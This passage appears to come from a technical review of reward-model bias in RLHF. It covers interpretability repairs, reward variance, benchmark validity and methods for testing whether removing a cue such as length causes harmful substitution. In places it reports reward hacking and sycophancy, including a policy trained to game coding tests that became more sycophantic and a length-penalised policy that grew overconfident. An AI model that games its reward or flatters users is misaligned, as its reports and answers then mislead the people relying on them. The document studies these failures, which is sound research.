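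SteerRM raised overall accuracy without improving Normal accuracy, which suggests that the gains do not come from better judgement. The Skywork model started at about 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard. Its log-odds of being correct fell by 0.43 on Easy and rose by 0.37 on Hard, so the two changes nearly cancel. Average accuracy still rises because the same change in log-odds moves an accuracy near 50% much further than one near 90%.

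*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies sparse autoencoders to judgements that reversed after paraphrasing or an added sentence. For the larger Skywork V2 model on hh-rlhf, a classifier using the autoencoder features distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, while one using the model's raw internal state was close to chance (50.9%). GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the higher accuracy may partly come from detecting GPT-4o's wording.

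The paper tests two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the features that became more active after the changes. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the score without changing the internal state. The adjustment is trained to restore the right order in altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. In the table, "recovered" is the share of reversed judgements that the repair corrected, and "kept" is the share of correct judgements on unaltered pairs that stayed correct. Without either repair, the two models scored 87.0% and 83.0% on RewardBench 2.

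| Skywork V2 model | Change | Repair | Recovered | Kept | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Paraphrase | Steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama, 8B | Paraphrase | Correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama, 8B | Added sentence | Steering | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama, 8B | Added sentence | Correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen, 4B | Paraphrase | Steering | 44.0% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
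| Qwen, 4B | Paraphrase | Correction | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, 4B | Added sentence | Steering | 60.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 4B | Added sentence | Correction | 95.2% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

Correction worked well against added sentences, which came from a short list of templates, but poorly against paraphrases. Detecting that someone has reworded a pair evidently isn't enough to tell which response is better. Steering lowered the Qwen model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 20 points, and the drop was nearly the same whichever features it suppressed. The drop probably occurs because the rebuilt internal state is never a perfect copy of the original.

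### Are cues stored separately from quality?

Editing a reward model to remove a cue works best if the model stores the cue separately from its estimate of quality, since the edit can then leave the estimate intact. Formatting comes closest to being stored separately. Sun and colleagues could suppress ten autoencoder features for formatting with almost no effect on Normal accuracy, whereas suppressing the raw difference in internal activity severely reduced it. Formatting is therefore mixed with other information in the raw activity, but an autoencoder can separate much of it.

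Most of the format features were in layers 1 to 3, near the input. The search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the original language model and reconstructed the reward model's later layers poorly. Early layers respond to the text itself, so features for asterisks and headings are expected there. These features could be separate from signs of quality at that stage even if the model combines the two later.

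The repair reduced the gap between the Skywork model's accuracy on Easy and on Hard from 42 points to 28. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which RM-Bench also varies and which removing Markdown features does not address. If so, length and formatting affect the reward at least partly through different features.

*HARVE* studies subtler failures. It compares the internal states of long and short good answers to find a general style direction, then splits each failure direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. The average cosine between failure and style directions was 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted failures by 0.8 points, while removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The researchers conclude that the failures come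 from directions that interact.

Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose a bad answer leads by 1.0 because style adds 0.6 to its lead, the remainder adds another 0.6, and everything else favours the good answer by 0.2. Removing either part leaves the bad answer ahead by 0.4, and removing both puts the good answer ahead by 0.2. Accuracy changes only when the ranking does, so removing one part alone has little effect on it. Because the reward head is linear, the contributions to the average score gap must add up in this way. The results still suggest that these failures mix general polish with something specific to each type, so an edit aimed at style alone would miss much of the problem.

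Beigi and colleagues found signs of a link between different exploits. A hacker trained only to game coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic without being rewarded for it, and an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped to suppress others. The hacker's change could have happened entirely within the policy. The auditor result is more informative because the auditor takes the reward model's internal state as input, so its success on other exploits suggests that they leave similar traces there. Those traces may not be the cues themselves, since an auditor could also succeed by detecting text from a policy that has trained too long against the reward model.

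## What a test score says about training

Researchers usually judge a repair by a test score, such as Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, and only sometimes train a policy against the repaired reward model. Relying on the score alone assumes that a reward model with a better score will produce a better policy. There is little direct evidence for this, and there are theoretical reasons why it can fail.

### Four reward models and their policies

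Liu and colleagues examined whether a reward model's RM-Bench score is related to the performance of policies trained against it. They used the four Tulu 2.5 reward models trained on hh-rlhf, Nectar, Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena. Other researchers had already used PPO to train a policy against each one. Liu and colleagues compared the policies' results on reasoning, programming and safety tests with the reward models' accuracy in the matching parts of RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

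The paper's abstract calls this a strong correlation, which overstates the evidence. The p-values correspond to about 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three subjects. If those points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from -0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The real uncertainty is greater because each reward model contributes three points. So the data don't establish that RM-Bench predicts training results, or that it does so better than RewardBench.

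Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that programming answers tend to share one style. That is plausible, but choosing the measure separately for each subject makes it easier to find a high correlation.

A second comparison bears more directly on surface cues because it uses Arena-Hard-Auto, a chatbot benchmark that can score answers with or without an adjustment for length and Markdown. Policies lost less from the adjustment when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy on Chat. This is the expected direction, but even a perfect match between the rankings of four reward models and their four policies would happen by chance one time in 24. The reward model trained on hh-rlhf also had the best overall accuracy on both Hard and Normal pairs, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena had the worst on both, so one can't tell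 from these four models whether resistance to style or general accuracy made the difference.

Evidence about other benchmarks is mixed at best. Besides the negative link among top models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy. They also cite RewardBench 2's developers, who found that a high score may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy have different origins.

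### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly will always pick the best one available. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the same reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this with the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

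variance = average of ( r(x, y) - mean score )²

taken over the responses y that the policy writes. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn at random.

Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable when it scores above the policy's average. If all the likely responses get almost the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

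variance^(-1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The harder part of the proof is to rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The same bound applies to true quality.

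A policy can learn slowly even from a highly accurate reward model, because the model can rank every response correctly but give nearly equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to write. Learning can also be quick with a very inaccurate reward model. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses, and the reward model scores one excellent response far above the rest but ranks the other 999 in reverse. Of the 499,500 pairs of responses, it correctly orders only the 999 that include the excellent one, so its accuracy is 0.2%. The policy will still move quickly towards the excellent response if it already writes it now and then. A policy that almost never writes it would get nearly equal scores for its responses and learn very slowly, so the best reward model depends on the starting policy.

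The proofs about fast learning use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ordinary language models. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its labels. Each was trained on a different share of "on-policy" pairs, which the starting policy wrote, and the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a version of the gold reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. The table shows some of these reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

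| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

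A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with the compressed gold reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall because of reward hacking.

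After one pass of training, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at -0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with improvement.

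Of the five trained reward models, the one in the third row was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. RewardBench and RM-Bench also use responses from language models other than the policy, so such a reward model could score well on them.

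A surface cue can produce high variance, so high variance isn't a sign of quality either. A reward model that strongly favours length will give widely spread scores to a policy whose answers vary in length, and the policy will quickly learn to write longer ones. In a test of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every starting policy and the largest rise in its own score. It was also inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match.

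### A small average error can become a large one

Accuracy ignores the size of errors. Average error accounts for size, but a low average error does not in general guarantee a good policy either. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a small expected error on its test distribution and still lead to high regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy.

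Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers have a true quality of 1 and get a score of 1 from the reward model. The remaining answer has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 2. The average error is only 0.002, and a test of 1,000 random answers would include no bad answers 37% of the time.

At the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. The policy then gives the bad answer 96% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.999 to 0.04. With β = 0.2, it gives the bad answer 13% of the time. The test result is the same in both cases, so predicting the damage from the average error also requires knowing how strongly the policy will be optimised and where the errors are.

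### What can happen when a developer removes a cue

Lamparth and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to repairs. They compare the prompts and responses used to test a reward model, which they call the audit distribution, with the distribution of responses that a policy produces after training.

In their basic example of a repair, a developer approximates the reward model's scores on the audit responses by a weighted sum of measured features:

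r ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + …

The developer then subtracts the part due to length:

r_new = r - g₁ × length

If the developer refits the weighted sum on the same responses, the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged. The repair will therefore always pass a check of the length weight, so passing is no evidence of how a policy will respond to the new reward.

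Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results by comparing a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original.

| True quality | No other surface cue changes | Another surface cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A proof shows that no score computed only from the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to pairwise accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and correlations with length, and it holds even if the score uses the true quality of every audit response.

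A small example is enough to prove this. Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations. True reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The three are uncorrelated in the audit data. The repair removes length.

If a starting model's responses follow a bell curve, optimising a weighted sum of features moves the average of each feature by

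(1/β) × (sum of the weights × the feature's correlations with each of the others and itself)

Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by -1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by -1/β times the correlation between length and quality. Both correlations are across the starting model's responses, which the audit data don't contain. The table covers four starting models with β = 1.

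| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | Success |
| -0.50 | -0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | Success with a side effect |
| -0.50 | 0.25 | +0.50 | -0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | -0.50 | Overcorrection |

Discouraging length helps if a model's longer answers tend to be worse and does harm if they tend to be better. All four rows have the same reward model, repair and audit scores.

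The published proof uses a positive correlation of 0.5 between length and the second cue, so the second cue becomes less common in its example of substitution. This counts because the definition includes any change in another cue, even a decrease. That stretches the word "substitution", since a policy that uses two cues less has not swapped one for the other. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, gives the more worrying case, where the second cue becomes more common, and the argument still holds.

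### How far the proof reaches

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail to separate these results, not that they usually do. It applies only when the starting model's responses differ from the audit responses. If the audit responses come from the starting model and β is known, a tester can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. Lamparth and colleagues accept this exception but point out that the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. The rare bad answer in the earlier example would cause this problem.

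The framework also rests on several assumptions:

- The policy answers single prompts and reaches the optimum under the KL penalty.
- Rewards and features are bounded for the starting model's responses.
- No feature duplicates a combination of the others, and each can change while the others stay fixed.
- One can say which features are spurious, meaning that true quality doesn't depend on them once the other features are known.

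Length often fails the last condition, because a longer answer may be more complete. Under the framework, length is then part of quality, and a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution. The third condition can also fail. For example, a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, so their number can't vary freely while length stays fixed.

According to a second theorem, one can identify the result correctly by measuring true quality and every spurious cue in both policies' responses. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the results. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, but finding a trustworthy measure of true quality is still the hard part.

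Lamparth and colleagues describe two further complications. First, a correction depends on the data used to estimate it. If a reward model's score falls with length among short answers and rises among long ones, a developer who tests only short answers will measure a negative effect, and removing it will add a bonus for length. In one of their simulations, moving the average of the targeted feature in the audit data changed the feature's estimated weight from 1.0 to -1.4, and changed the outcome of the correction from harmful substitution to success with a side effect.

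Second, removing a cue changes the overall spread of the scores. In the bell-curve example, the variance of the score on the audit data falls from 3 to 2. PPO training often rescales scores to a standard spread. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation on the audit data would raise the weight of confidence from 1/√3 to 1/√2, an increase of 22%. The policy would then gain more from sounding confident than before the repair, although the rescaling would not change any ranking on the test.

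### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues also tested for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 leader on RewardBench 2. The reward was

r(x, y) - λ × (number of tokens)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps with β = 0.02 and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those that had the largest one. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The AUROC is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence carries no information.

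| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The penalty cut response length by 17%, as intended. But the policy also became more confident, its confidence became less informative, and its TriviaQA score fell by 15 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. There was also no significant change in how often the policy gave in when a user disagreed.

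Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes, which count as harmful substitution by the definitions above. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism Lamparth and colleagues propose, in which optimisation shifts from length to confidence. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, so a policy penalised for each token might drop them even if confidence did not affect the reward model's scores. Accuracy might also have fallen because the policy left out useful working. Scoring confident and hedged answers of equal length with the reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

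The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and a fixed penalty. Most of the repairs discussed earlier are less blunt, and the result doesn't show that they would have the same side effects.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer of the post were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy did not rise significantly on the measure used in the training run.

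### Published repairs under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published methods for removing length bias, using best-of-n selection with five reward models. One method estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like an almost complete success.

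That figure pools the responses to all the prompts, whereas best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. The difference can be large, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 |
| A | 200 | 0.0 |
| B | 300 | 1.5 |
| B | 400 | 0.5 |

The correlation over all four responses is zero, but best-of-n would choose the shorter response to both prompts. Similarly, on AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter responses within prompts, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than the original. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all five reward models ended up favouring longer responses.

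The repair had a mixed effect on the selected answers, although it appeared from the pooled correlation to have worked everywhere. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one.

### The survey of 30 repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and concluded that none reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. The works fall into three groups:

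| Evidence about trained or selected responses | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True quality rose, but the work did not track the other cues needed | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true quality | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the decline appeared only in the retest by Lamparth and colleagues. One of these is *One Bias After Another*, by a team that includes Lamparth and Fein. Its method still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

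The lack of evidence for a clean success doesn't show that substitution occurred. The 12 works in the second row did find better responses, which may be all that a developer needs, and a small side effect might be acceptable. The criterion is also new and strict, so it isn't surprising that earlier work fails to meet it. The more useful finding is that none of the 30 works measured how confident a policy's responses were, although a length penalty discourages the hedging that makes an answer less confident.

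### How to test a repair

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing repairs on what policies write, and Razin and colleagues' results add two measurements that a tester can make before training. Together they suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose at least two starting models from different families, and list the cues to track. The list should include at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy.
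2. Draw several responses to each prompt from each starting model. Measure the reward model's accuracy and variance on them before and after the repair, comparing responses within each prompt. Record the overall spread of the scores as well.
3. Optimise against the original reward and the repaired one with the same settings, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning.
4. Compare the true quality of the resulting responses, using verified answers or human judgements where possible, and measure the change in every listed cue.
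5. Repeat the test with only part of the cue removed. If quality is higher than with no repair, the full repair went too far. If every partial repair also lowers quality, the cue probably carried useful information.

Small changes will appear by chance, so the tester needs a margin of error for each measurement. With three independent cues and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95³, or about 14%. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real changes.

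In the third step, best-of-n takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it is a weaker test. With n = 16, the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 1.8 nats, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. A repair that passes with best-of-16 could still fail in a long training run.

The procedure can also miss any cue that isn't on the list. A clean result shows only that there was "no substitution within the measured panel", as Lamparth and colleagues put it. Adv-RM found by searching that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward overrates text without punctuation, which tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would not have revealed. A tester might find other unlisted cues by running such a search against the repaired reward model and reading a sample of the trained policy's responses.
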